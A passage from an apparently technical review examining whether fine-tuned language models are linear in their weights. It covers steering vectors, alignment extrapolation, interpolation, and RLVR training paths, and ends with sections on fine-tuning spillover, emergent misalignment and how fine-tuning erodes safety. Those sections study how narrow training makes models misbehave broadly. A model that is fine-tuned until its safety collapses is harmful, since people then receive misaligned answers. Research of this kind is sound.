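| α_v | Ordinary, helpfulness | Ordinary, verbosity | Tangent, helpfulness | Tangent, verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.3 | 49.5 | 51.8 | 55.1 |
| 1 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 56.6 | 59.7 |
| 1.5 | 50.1 | 46.9 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| 2 | 39.2 | 24.4 | 55.8 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 12.0 | 51.7 | 37.1 |
| 5 | 33.1 | 10.0 | 44.7 | 20.6 |

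The ordinary model changes little up to α_v = 1.5, then loses 11 points of helpfulness and 22 points of verbosity by α_v = 2. The tangent model changes gradually throughout and gives a better trade-off in this range. At α_v = 4.5, its verbosity score is 24.3, almost the same as the ordinary model's at α_v = 2, but its helpfulness is 46.6, compared with 39.2 for the ordinary model.

The tangent model's scores change gradually but not linearly. Its helpfulness rises by 5 points and then falls by 12. Its verbosity also rises at first, although the verbosity vector was supposed to lower it. If the evaluation used the linearized model, these reversals occurred even though the logits were exactly linear.

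The contrast in pairwise accuracy is sharper. With the ordinary vectors, helpfulness accuracy was 79.9% when α_h was 1 and α_v was 0, but dropped to 44.6% at α_v = 0.3 and 38.9% at α_v = 0.4. With the tangent vectors, it stayed between 78% and 80% up to α_v = 1. The ordinary verbosity vector alone gave 71.0%, so the drop came from combining the two vectors, as one would expect if they interact strongly. Accuracy can't confirm that they do, because it depends only on which of two log-probabilities is higher.

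Linearization may not explain the whole difference between the methods. Erdogan chose the learning rates separately and trained the ordinary vectors at a rate five times as high for helpfulness and twice as high for verbosity, so the same coefficient doesn't necessarily represent the same amount of training in both methods. A cleaner test would put the ordinary vectors into the linearized model and the tangent vectors into the ordinary network. Either swap would change only the model's curvature.

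The reward scores also contain inconsistencies. The ordinary model with α_h = 1 and α_v = 0 appears in all three sweeps, with helpfulness scores of 31.5, 50.5 and 51.3, although greedy decoding should produce nearly the same answers each time. Reversing the order of the scores in the two shorter sweeps changes the three values to 51.1, 51.1 and 51.3, so those scores were probably listed in reverse. The tangent model's scores at α_h = α_v = 1 differ by about 5 points between two sweeps, and would still differ by about 2 points after the same correction. Small differences between the methods are therefore weak evidence that either is better.

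Training also had limited success with verbosity. At every setting of the two coefficients, both methods ranked fewer than half of the held-out verbosity pairs correctly. Erdogan acknowledges that this preference was difficult to improve and that the method needs testing on more datasets, larger models and more than two preferences.

In both methods, the helpfulness and verbosity vectors were nearly orthogonal in most layers, slightly more so in the tangent version. Erdogan interprets this as a sign that the preferences are separate, but combining the ordinary vectors still cut helpfulness accuracy in half.

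### Extrapolating an alignment delta

Researchers can also extrapolate a single alignment delta. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this method ExPO in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, the later version of their work on alignment extrapolation. They start from a chat model before and after preference training and apply more than the full alignment delta. Their α is the amount beyond the trained model, so the mixing coefficient used here is 1 + α.

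Their argument treats alignment as a single score ω that depends on the weights:

ω(θ0 + ατ) ≈ ω(θ0) + α∇ω(θ0)·τ

Setting α to 1 shows that the slope ∇ω(θ0)·τ is approximately the improvement from training, which is positive. The score should therefore keep rising as α increases, up to the trained model and some way beyond it.

To check the approximation, Zheng and colleagues blended several open models with the same models before preference training. The reward rose with α between 0 and 1, as predicted. Like other interpolation tests, this one is easy to pass, because the slope used in the argument comes from the trained model's own score.

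Their next experiment allows a stricter test. They trained Zephyr-7B with DPO for 10%, 20%, 40% or 100% of the usual number of steps, then searched for the best α for each model. The table gives average rewards on 805 instructions. The model scored 3.42 before DPO. The last two columns give the reward at the best α predicted by a straight line through the results at α = 0 and 1, and by a parabola that passes through the same two points and peaks at the best α.

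| Share of training | Reward at α = 1 | Best α | Reward at best α | Straight line | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.97 | 9.0 | 6.57 | 8.37 | 6.04 |
| 20% | 4.70 | 3.5 | 6.95 | 7.90 | 6.03 |
| 40% | 5.77 | 1.5 | 6.75 | 6.95 | 6.06 |
| 100% | 6.16 | 1.3 | 6.52 | 6.98 | 6.31 |

The straight line correctly predicts that extrapolation raises the reward, but it always predicts too high a reward. The actual extra gain is between 44% and 83% of what the line predicts. Some overestimate is unavoidable because Zheng and colleagues chose each α to give the highest reward on a separate set of prompts, and a straight line has no peak. The parabola always predicts too low a reward, so the reward seems to stay closer to the straight line than a parabola would and then fall more steeply. Zheng and colleagues report sharp drops when α is too large, with models producing gibberish or failing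 to end their answers. Measurements taken before the peak may therefore give little warning of the drop.

ExPO works well in practice. The model with 20% of the training won 12.9% of comparisons against a GPT-4 baseline, after a correction for answer length. Extrapolation raised this to 21.3%, higher than the fully trained model's 17.3%. Zheng and colleagues also used ExPO to improve twelve released models, with 1.8 billion to 70 billion weights, by up to 4.5 percentage points on the same benchmark.

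They argue that extrapolation stops helping when the total weight change becomes too large for the first-order approximation. The best α falls as training gets longer, which is consistent with this. Preference training also changed the Zephyr model very little. The typical change per weight was about 6 × 10⁻⁶, roughly one thirtieth of the change during the earlier supervised training.

Distance is probably not the only limit. When Zheng and colleagues used training data biased towards long answers, the best α after 10% of the training fell from 9.0 to 1.2. After 40%, even an α of 1.1 did not improve the reward. The trained models already wrote answers about two or three times as long at α = 1, and extrapolation made the answers even longer with almost no gain in reward. If a delta contains an unwanted tendency as well as the intended preference, extrapolation strengthens both, even in a perfectly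 linear model.

The choice of starting model also matters. Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its instruction-tuned version lowered the reward, and extrapolating between two separately trained chat models did not help. For the separately trained pairs, Zheng and colleagues suggest that alignment may peak at a point between the two models and decline from there. Moving past the second model would then make alignment worse, even if the second model is better aligned than the first.

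### Uneven behaviour along the path

Sweeps of character traits can look smooth, but they aren't necessarily close to linear. Sun, Baek and Kim's personality scores have a correlation above 0.9 with α, which still allows a lot of curvature. A score that rose in proportion to α² would have a correlation of about 0.97 with α over the same 20 strengths.

Blending can also produce an abrupt switch. *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) blended two released versions of Qwen3-4B. The instruct version (α = 0) answers directly, while the thinking version (α = 1) first writes out its reasoning and ends it with a special marker. The table gives results on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Length is the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words).

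| α | IFEval, answers with marker (%) | IFEval, accuracy (%) | IFEval, length | AIME, accuracy (%) | AIME, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1,174 | 46.6 | 15,097 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 4,933 | 52.2 | 16,794 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 70.2 | 6,492 | 55.8 | 12,448 |
| 0.5 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 2,932 | 62.5 | 11,189 |
| 0.6 | 99.6 | 85.9 | 1,445 | 71.0 | 12,681 |
| 0.8 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 1,556 | 80.5 | 17,574 |
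| 1 | 100.0 | 86.6 | 2,091 | 80.4 | 22,813 |

The switch to marked reasoning happens almost entirely between α = 0.4 and 0.6. Accuracy on mathematics rises steadily until α = 0.8, where the blend matches the thinking model's accuracy while using 23% fewer tokens. On IFEval, however, the blends at 0.4 and 0.5 are far less accurate than either original model.

The log-odds of using the marker change much more evenly than the percentages, so the abrupt switch need not mean that linearity fails. On IFEval, the log-odds are −4.1, 0.8 and 5.5 at α = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which is close to a straight line. The next table repeats this check wherever three neighbouring blends have percentages clearly between 0 and 100. The prediction for the middle blend assumes that its log-odds lie on a straight line between those of its neighbours. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and the 30B model is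 a larger Qwen3 model that Wu and colleagues also tested.

| Model and test | α values | Answers with marker (%) | Middle value predicted from log-odds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, IFEval | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 1.6, 69.9, 99.6 | 67 |
| 4B, GPQA | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 4.0, 66.4, 99.7 | 79 |
| 30B, IFEval | 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 | 4.9, 34.2, 74.3 | 28 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 | 1.5, 34.8, 90.1 | 27 |

The predictions are within 13 points in all four cases. They are weak evidence that the logits are linear, because they cover only a narrow part of the path and average over many prompts. But they do show that the sudden switch is not evidence against linearity.

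The dip on IFEval may occur because long reasoning appears at a lower α than the marker that separates reasoning from the answer. By α = 0.4, answers are more than five times as long as the instruct model's, but hardly any contain the marker. In one example, when asked to choose one of three phrases, the blend at α = 0.4 reasoned at length, produced a tool-calling marker instead of the one that ends reasoning, and then gave its choice. A program that checks instruction-following would probably treat all of that reasoning as part of the answer. Wu and colleagues attribute the dip to prompts that limit the length of the answer.

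Blending only some of the layers gives another result that may be less nonlinear than it looks. Wu and colleagues blended parts of the 4B model at α = 0.8 and kept the instruct model's weights everywhere else. On AIME, the marker appeared in 11% of answers when they blended only the middle third of the layers, 31% when they blended only the last third, and 100% when they blended both, far more than the 42% the separate results add up to.

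Additive log-odds would give nearly the same result. The instruct model never produced the marker in these tests, so its log-odds are probably below about −7. If so, the middle third alone raises them by at least 5, to −2.1, and the last third alone raises them by at least 6, to −0.8. Adding both increases to −7 gives log-odds of about 4, or a probability of 98%, and a lower starting value would give a higher probability.

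## Does the straight path of reinforcement learning show that the model is linear?

In a blending experiment, the researcher chooses the straight line between two finished models. Some reinforcement learning runs seem to follow such a line on their own, with most weights changing at a nearly constant rate throughout training, as do the log-probabilities of tokens. This is weaker support for the tangent explanation than it looks, because most of the evidence is about change over time, and a model can change steadily over time without being linear in its weights.

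In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks which are correct, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Preference training instead uses judgements of which answer is better, often through a learned reward model, and usually adds a KL penalty.

### Lines fitted to weights and tokens

The main evidence comes from *Not All Steps are Informative* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and its expanded version, *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. The expanded version covers twelve RLVR runs on models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights.

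They took a random sample of weights, left out those that never changed, and fitted a straight line to each remaining weight's value over the training steps. For tokens, they had the starting model write 64 answers to each problem in a mathematics competition. They then computed the log-probability of each token in those same answers at every later checkpoint and fitted a line to it. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1. The table gives median values for some of the runs. GRPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement learning algorithms, and SGD is plain gradient descent without Adam's rescaling.

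| Starting model | Training | R², weights | R², tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 0.845 | 0.831 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO, ten times the learning rate | 0.835 | 0.783 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO with SGD | 0.810 | 0.768 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | REINFORCE++ | 0.732 | 0.758 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO, no prior supervised stage | 0.868 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO, instruction following | 0.811 | 0.826 |
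| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.426 | 0.344 |

Every RLVR run had a median above 0.7 for both weights and tokens. The tokens whose log-probabilities changed most also tended to change most linearly. Many were words such as "wait" and "but", which steer the reasoning. The log-probabilities of tokens in arithmetic steps barely changed.

The supervised run is a poor comparison because it used a different model, different data and a learning rate a thousand times that of most RLVR runs. The RLVR runs also had no KL penalty, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether training with a learned reward model would look the same.

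### What a high R² can and can't show

R² against time can be high even when nothing is moving steadily in one direction. Nelson and Kang, in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* (1984), found that a random walk without drift gives an R² of about 0.44, regardless of its length. The next table compares this value with the R² of some simple paths, where time t runs from 0 to 1.

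| Path | R² against time |
|---|---|
| Random walk without drift | about 0.44 |
| Fast start that levels off, 1 − e^(−10t) | 0.48 |
| Slower version of the same path, 1 − e^(−5t) | 0.74 |
| One jump halfway, otherwise constant | 0.75 |
| Steady acceleration, t² | 0.94 |
| Output (1 + t)² of the two-weight network | 0.99 |

The RLVR medians are well above the random-walk value, which suggests that most of the sampled weights drift in one direction. The supervised median of 0.43 is close to the random-walk value, but a weight that moves quickly towards its final value and then stays there scores about the same, so the supervised weights didn't necessarily move at random.

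Even a perfectly linearized model can produce such a path. With squared loss and small gradient steps, each component of the error shrinks exponentially, so a weight can follow the levelling-off path in the table exactly. A low R² against time is therefore no evidence against the tangent regime.

A high R² is also weak evidence that the model is linear. In the table's last row, both weights of the two-weight network rise steadily from 1 to 2. A straight line fits the output almost perfectly, even though the linearized model misses a third of the change.

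If the weights move in a straight line at constant speed, the token measurements give some information about the function. Training time then corresponds to the mixing coefficient α, and a token's log-probability over time is its log-probability along the line between the two models. But this is only an interpolation test, and an especially lenient one, because the line's slope and starting value are both fitted to the data, and the slope need not match the one at the base weights. The test answers also came from the starting model, so they contain little of the text that only the trained model would write.

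### Why the weights drift steadily

The first version of the paper attributed the straight path to Adam, whose steps depend more on how consistent a gradient is than on how large it is. The SGD run is evidence against Adam being the main cause, since its median is only slightly lower. The paper's results table lists the SGD run's learning rate as 10⁻⁶, but the appendix gives 0.1 to 1, which is more plausible because SGD doesn't enlarge small gradients.

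Small updates don't seem to be the main cause of the straight paths either. Raising the learning rate tenfold, which makes Adam's steps about ten times as large, lowered the median for weights only slightly, from 0.845 to 0.835. The paths also stayed straight in a model without a prior supervised stage. Wang and colleagues conclude that the steady drift does not depend mainly on small weight changes. Their conclusion is about the path and doesn't establish whether the outputs are linear in the weights.

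Training can also go badly while following a straight path. Wang and colleagues report that raising the learning rate tenfold caused frequent crashes and reduced accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 42% to 32%.

Their preferred explanation for the straight path is noise in the gradient. A reward based only on whether the final answer is correct gives a very noisy gradient, and a single gradient has a correlation below 0.03 with the overall direction of training. They argue that the noise drowns out fine adjustments, so only a persistent drift accumulates.

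To test this, they added noise to supervised fine-tuning by reversing the sign of the loss on randomly chosen tokens, which trains the model to make those tokens less likely. The median R² for weights rose from 0.426 to 0.582. In another version, they cut each training sequence at a random point and sometimes reversed the sign of the loss on everything before the cut, which gave 0.568. With too much noise, R² fell again.

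The test supports their explanation only weakly, because reversing signs also slows training. If a quarter of the tokens have the wrong sign, and the tokens' gradients are otherwise similar, the average gradient is half as large. In the table of simple paths, halving the speed of the levelling-off path raises R² from 0.48 to 0.74 without any noise. The best noisy supervised run was also well below the lowest RLVR run, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation.

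### A theorem that assumes the tangent regime

Wang and colleagues also prove that the average gradient in a simplified version of GRPO keeps nearly the same direction. Let p be the model's current success rate. Take the correct answers that the starting model writes, and let v be the average gradient of their log-probabilities at the starting weights. Then

average gradient ≈ √(p/(1 − p)) · v

with an error that grows with the distance from the starting weights.

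The theorem assumes the tangent regime, in which the gradient of every answer's log-probability changes little near the starting weights. It shows that this regime can lead to a straight path, but gives no reason to infer the regime from a straight path. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption partly by citing Malladi and colleagues, whose results on classification tasks were mixed.

The speed can also change while the direction stays constant. As the success rate goes from 20% to 80%, the factor in front of v rises from 0.5 to 2, so plain gradient descent would move the weights four times as fast. Adam's rescaling would remove much of this difference.

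### The quadratic term in a single layer

Wang and colleagues address linearity in the weights more directly by asking how a steady change in the weights could produce a steady change in the outputs. Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. As training proceeds, W changes, and so does x, because the earlier layers have changed too. If both change linearly with time, the layer's output is

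(W₀ + tΔW)(x₀ + tΔx) = W₀x₀ + t(ΔW x₀ + W₀Δx) + t²ΔWΔx

The last term is quadratic, so it should make the output curve, but Wang and colleagues found that it was uniformly small in a representative layer. Most of the output's change came from W₀Δx, the original weights applied to the change in input.

If the matrix and vector are single numbers, this is the two-weight network again. When W and x both start at 1, the quadratic term is about 0.5% of the change if both rise by 1%, and about 5% if both rise by 10%.

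This is evidence that the curvature arising within such a layer is small, but it doesn't show whether the whole network is linear. The changed input Δx can contain curvature from earlier layers. In the earlier example of a signal passing through 32 layers, suppose training raises every layer's factor from 1 to 1.01. In the last layer, the quadratic term is only about 1% of the output's change. But the final output rises by 37%, while the linearized model predicts 32%, so it misses about 15% of the change. If the factors rose steadily during training, a linear fit of the output against time would still have an R² of about 0.998.

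The build-up is smaller in real transformers, but the calculation leaves out the curvature of their attention scores, activation functions and normalization. Wang and colleagues say roughly the same analysis applies to attention layers, but they show measurements only for the linear layer.

### Predicting later checkpoints

A more demanding test is to predict where training will go. Wang and colleagues took the weights W(t₀) and W(t₁) at two checkpoints and extended the line between them:

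W(t) = W(t₀) + β[W(t₁) − W(t₀)], where β = (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)

When t₀ is 0, this is the same as adding the task vector from the first t₁ steps with a mixing coefficient of β. The only difference from extrapolating a finished alignment delta is that training continues, so there are real later checkpoints to compare with.

When weights were extrapolated from checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose until a predicted step of around 900, where β is 3, and then fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in estimating each weight's slope, which grow in proportion to β. Curvature in the network could also cause the decline, and the accuracy curve isn't enough to tell which is responsible.

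Alternating real training with extrapolation keeps the errors from building up. On a schedule of 20 training steps followed by 100 extrapolated ones, the model passed 38% accuracy on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training took 1,100, or 6.1 times as many. The reduction was smaller at a higher target. To reach 40% accuracy, ordinary training needed 1.6 times as many real steps as a schedule of 100 training and 100 extrapolated steps.

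They also extrapolated the logits of two checkpoints instead of the weights. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark was 46.7%, compared with 44.8% for standard training. This suggests that useful changes in the outputs continue in the same direction, at least for a while. But it doesn't test whether the outputs are linear in the weights, because the method doesn't extrapolate the weights.

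### Two meanings of rank-1

Other researchers have found even simpler patterns in reinforcement learning updates, which they call rank-1. The term covers two different findings.

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took the total change that reinforcement learning made to each weight matrix and kept only its largest singular component, a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another. After rescaling this component to the size of the full update, they recovered about 99% of the trained models' reasoning performance on average. The same method didn't work for supervised fine-tuning or distillation.

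Cai and colleagues also report that this component evolves linearly, but their R² is for a regression against benchmark accuracy instead of time. Each component is described by a vector with many entries, and a regression with far more inputs than checkpoints can easily fit well.

In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treated each weight matrix as one long vector and found the single direction that best described its movement over training. For most matrices, the position along this direction fitted a straight line in time with an R² above 0.98.

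That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a random walk can produce a similar one. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studies random walks without drift in spaces with many more dimensions than the walk has steps. The main direction of such a walk accounts for about 60% of its variance, and the position along it follows half a cosine wave. A straight line fits half a cosine wave with an R² of 0.986.

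Wei and colleagues measured movement from the starting weights without first subtracting the average position. Measured this way, a random walk's movement along its main direction traces a quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of about 0.96. In one matrix they plot, the main direction accounted for 81% of the variance among the top five, while a random walk would give about 84%. Neither the R² nor the variance share does much to distinguish steady drift from random wandering.

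Their predictions are better evidence. From the first 75 of 500 training steps, they extrapolated along the main direction and matched the fully trained model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, in two of three cases (71.6% against 71.5%, and 85.6% against 85.5%). For Qwen3-8B-Base, extrapolating from the first 100 steps gave 87.4% against 88.5%. Extrapolating from the early steps of a random walk would not improve accuracy like this. But matching accuracy doesn't prove that the predicted weights match the trained ones, since moving further in any helpful direction could raise accuracy.

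*Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the claim that the path is linear. Chen, Qian and colleagues fitted lines to the largest singular components at the first ten checkpoints and used those lines to predict the next five. For more than half of the updates, R² was below zero, so the predictions were worse than using the average of the later values.

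Both results can be right. Chen and colleagues computed the component separately at each checkpoint, so its direction can rotate, whereas Wei and colleagues used one direction for the whole period. Small prediction errors can also produce a low R² over such a short window. If a weight moves at constant speed, a constant prediction error of 11% of the distance it has travelled makes R² negative over those five checkpoints.

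Neither kind of rank-1 pattern makes the network linear. In the two-weight network, each layer has only one weight, so its update is rank-1 and can move in only one direction. The output still curves when both weights change.

### Extrapolated weights against extrapolated logits

One test of linearity in the weights is to extrapolate both the weights and the logits from the same two checkpoints, with the same coefficient. If the logits are linear in the weights, the two methods give identical models. Wei and colleagues ran both as baselines for their own method. The table gives average accuracies in percent over six mathematics benchmarks.

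| Model | Before training | Full training | Extrapolated weights | Extrapolated logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 28.4 | 28.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.2 | 42.3 | 40.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 30.8 | 47.1 | 43.7 | 40.7 |

Extrapolating the weights beat extrapolating the logits by 3 to 4 points on every model. If both methods extrapolated to step 500, as the set-up suggests, the coefficients were about 5 to 7, and the logits were not linear in the weights over that range. Rounding could also explain the gap. In bfloat16, neighbouring values near 20 are 0.125 apart, so extrapolating logits stored in that format would magnify rounding errors several times.

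The model can be nonlinear at such large coefficients and still be nearly linear over the original update. Under the quadratic approximation, the interpolation gap at a coefficient of 6.7 is about 38 times the tangent error at 1. Curvature that barely affects the model after 75 steps could therefore greatly affect the extrapolated model.

For a coefficient of 1, the most direct evidence is still Nguyen and colleagues' post-hoc linearization. It came close to the real network for DeepScaleR, which started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model as half of Wang and colleagues' RLVR runs. The result lacks a baseline, but it is better evidence than the straight path that the function is close to linear.

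Very long extrapolations can fail, sometimes abruptly. When Wei and colleagues applied their own method to Qwen3-8B-Base with only 50 observed steps, the extrapolated model scored 86.2% on MATH at step 400 but 22.7% at step 1,000, far below the base model's 73.9%. Observing 125 steps instead raised the score at step 1,000 to 85.6%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the same change lowered the score at step 1,000 from 78.3% to 50.9%. Observing more steps should normally make the estimated slope less noisy, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the failure on that model. The direction of training may have changed, or the network's output may not have stayed linear in the weights.

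## Why can a small update change behaviour in unexpected ways?

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a model answers unrelated prompts. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on one kind of bad answer, such as poor medical advice, starts to misbehave much more broadly. Even a small, nearly linear update can have surprising effects, so these failures don't necessarily count against the tangent explanation. The table sorts the documented failures by mechanism and addresses whether a linearized model would show them too.

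| Mechanism | What happens | In a linearized model too? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Training prompts and other prompts depend on the same weight directions | Yes |
| Bending path | Training starts in a harmless direction and then turns | Yes, though the network's curvature can add to it |
| Changing features | The Jacobian changes during training, which alters what the model learns and when | No |
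| Threshold | A gradual change in the logits flips the model's answer | Yes |

### Overlap between prompts

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, use the term fine-tuning spillover for unintended changes far from the training examples. One case they cite is a model that learned archaic names for birds and then answered unrelated questions with a 19th-century persona. They measure spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some other set of inputs, and they prove a lower bound on it:

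spillover ≥ c(γ‖r₀‖/σ)²

Here ‖r₀‖ is the size of the base model's errors on the fine-tuning examples, σ is the most that the outputs on those examples can change per unit of weight distance, and c is a constant. The tangent-space overlap γ is the least that the outputs on the other inputs can change when the weights move one unit in a direction that combines the gradients of the fine-tuning examples.

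The proof combines a lower bound on how far the weights move with a lower bound on how much that movement changes other outputs. To remove errors of size ‖r₀‖, the weights must move a distance of at least about ‖r₀‖/σ. Gradient descent moves them almost entirely along combinations of the training gradients, and each unit of movement in these directions changes the other outputs by at least γ. Analyses of lazy training normally use the fact that the distance is short to show that a network stays close to its linearization, but Awasthi and colleagues also need the lower bound on the distance.

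In the earlier example, the two inputs had gradients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and raising the first output by 1 also raised the second by 0.6. The spillover is therefore ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. This equals the bound, since γ is 0.6, ‖r₀‖ and σ are both 1, and c is ½ because the model is exactly linear.

The theorem covers gradient descent on squared loss and requires initial errors small enough that the Jacobian barely changes. The tangent explanation therefore predicts this kind of spillover, which someone could calculate in advance from the gradients at the base weights.

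The bound gets weaker as the fine-tuning set grows, because γ depends on the direction with the least effect. Suppose two fine-tuning examples have independent gradients, and the only other input has a single output. Some combination of the two gradients then leaves that output unchanged, so γ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, even if the actual spillover is large. Fine-tuning sets for language models usually have at least a hundred examples with many tokens each, so the bound may be too weak to be useful for them. It also measures only the size of a change, not whether the change is harmful.

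A penalty on weight distance doesn't remove overlap. In the two-input example, a penalty of strength λ shrinks the task vector from (1, 0) to (1/(1 + λ), 0). The intended change and the spillover shrink by the same factor, so the second output still moves 0.6 times as far as the first. Reducing the spillover while keeping the intended change requires a different direction, such as (1, −0.75), which a drift penalty produces.

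Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on a linear model and on a small network with one attention layer. They trained each model on inputs from two populations, changed the labels of a few inputs from one population, and fine-tuned the model on the relabelled inputs. They then measured the spillover, which is the change in the model's behaviour on the other population. When the inputs lay near two six-dimensional subspaces, spillover rose with the number of directions the subspaces shared. Penalizing weight distance in the attention network substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

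They also moved the second population farther away by giving it up to 80 times the variance of the first, or about 9 times the standard deviation. Spillover grew with distance. This is expected in the linear model, because multiplying an input by 9 multiplies the change in its output by 9. The result shows that spillover can reach inputs far from the training data, but it is weaker evidence for the role of overlapping directions than the subspace experiment.

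Whether overlap explains emergent misalignment is still an open question. Awasthi and colleagues call their explanation plausible but say it needs more detailed study on real language models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some related evidence. They measured how narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activations and found that the shifts on training prompts and on evaluation prompts occupied moderately to highly overlapping subspaces. They could also predict a fine-tuned model's alignment scores on particular questions from the activations those questions produced before the narrow fine-tuning.

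Both findings are consistent with the base model largely determining where spillover will appear. But activation shifts are not output gradients, and they can also overlap in a strongly nonlinear model. A direct test would compute γ, or the full first-order prediction J(x)τ, on the evaluation questions and compare it with the misbehaviour observed after fine-tuning.

### Paths that bend towards sensitive directions

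Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the first gradient has no component in the directions that matter for safety, because training later turns towards those directions.

One analysis measures safety by the average log-probability of ideal answers and assumes that the base model already gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers. Any loss of safety then equals a KL divergence, which for a small weight change τ is about ½τᵀFτ, where F is the Fisher matrix on the safety prompts. Safety is therefore most sensitive to weight changes in the directions where F is largest.

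The theory applies when three conditions, together called the Alignment Instability Condition, all hold. Low-rank sensitivity means that a few directions account for nearly all of F. Initial orthogonality means that the fine-tuning gradient g has almost no component in those directions. Curvature coupling means that Gg, where G is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, has a substantial component in those directions.

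The vector Gg matters because it describes how the gradient turns. If the weights follow the gradient continuously, they have moved by about −tg after a short time t. That move changes the gradient by −tGg, so the weights pick up an extra velocity of tGg. Adding this up over time gives

τ(t) = −tg + ½t²Gg + terms of order t³

In the sensitive directions the first term is nearly zero, so the drift grows as t², where t is the training time. The safety loss depends on the square of the drift, so it grows as t⁴. If q is the size of Gg in the sensitive directions, weighted by F, the loss is about q²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time quadruples the drift and multiplies the loss by 16.

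This applies only early in training, before terms of order t³ matter. If the first gradient has a small sensitive component of size ε, measured in the same way, the paper's lower bound on the drift becomes positive only after about time 2ε/q.

### Does the bending require a curved network?

Springer and colleagues describe their mechanism as a consequence of curved geometry, which makes it sound like a failure of the tangent regime. But the curvature in their derivation is that of the loss, and a loss can curve even when the network is exactly linear in its weights. By the chain rule,

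G = Σᵢ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ + Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖHᵢₖ

where i runs over training examples and k over logits. Jᵢ is the Jacobian, rᵢₖ and Aᵢ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, and Hᵢₖ contains the second derivatives of a logit with respect to the weights. The first sum is present in a linearized model. The second comes from the network's own curvature and vanishes in a linearized model.

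The first sum alone can bend the path. For example, a linear model could have two weights, a and b, that both start at 0. Its outputs on its two training examples are a + b and 2a − b, both with a target of 1, and a safety logit equals b.

At the start, the first example pushes b up and the second pushes it down by the same amount, so the first gradient changes only a and the safety logit stays the same. But the second example's output rises twice as fast, so its error shrinks sooner and its push on b weakens. The two pushes no longer cancel, and b grows, at first as 1.5t². Training ends at a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. The safety logit has moved by 1/3, even though its first derivative was zero at the start and the model has no curvature.

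The network's own curvature can produce the same early pattern. Suppose a single training example has output a + ab and target 1, and the safety logit is again b. Starting from a = b = 0, the first gradient again moves only a. As a grows, b has more effect on the output and starts to rise as ½t². It ends at about 0.27, whereas in the linearized model it would stay at 0. Drift that grows as t² can therefore come from either part of G, and one cannot determine which from the growth rate.

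The mechanism needs curvature in the loss but not in the network, so predictions based on the first gradient alone can fail even where the tangent approximation holds. Springer and colleagues write that gradient flow would follow a straight path if the parameter space were Euclidean and the Fisher matrix constant. The linear example contradicts this, because its path bends even though its Fisher matrix is constant under squared loss.

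The law for the safety loss is actually easier to justify for a linearized model than for a real network. The formula ½τᵀFτ leaves out terms of order ‖τ‖³. Since the weights move a distance proportional to t in harmless directions, the stated error could be of order t³, which exceeds t⁴ when t is small. A more careful expansion removes the t³ term if the first gradient has exactly no effect on the safety logits, but it leaves a change in those logits of

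½t²(JₛGg + gᵀHₛg)

where Jₛ and Hₛ are the first and second derivatives of a safety logit. The theory keeps the first part and leaves out the second, although both grow at the same rate. In a linearized model the second part is zero and the fourth-power law holds. In a real network it can strengthen the first part or cancel it, so the claim that safety loss is inevitable doesn't follow from the three conditions.

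Projection could separate the two sources of damage. Removing the component along the original sensitive directions from every update would stop the weights from drifting in those directions, whatever the shape of the fine-tuning loss. A linearized model would then stay safe. If a real model still became less safe, the cause would have to be a change in the Jacobian, or sensitivity in directions that the projection left out. Springer and colleagues argue that the projection must be updated as the sensitive directions change, but their main theorems assume those directions are fixed.

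### What the collapse experiments tested

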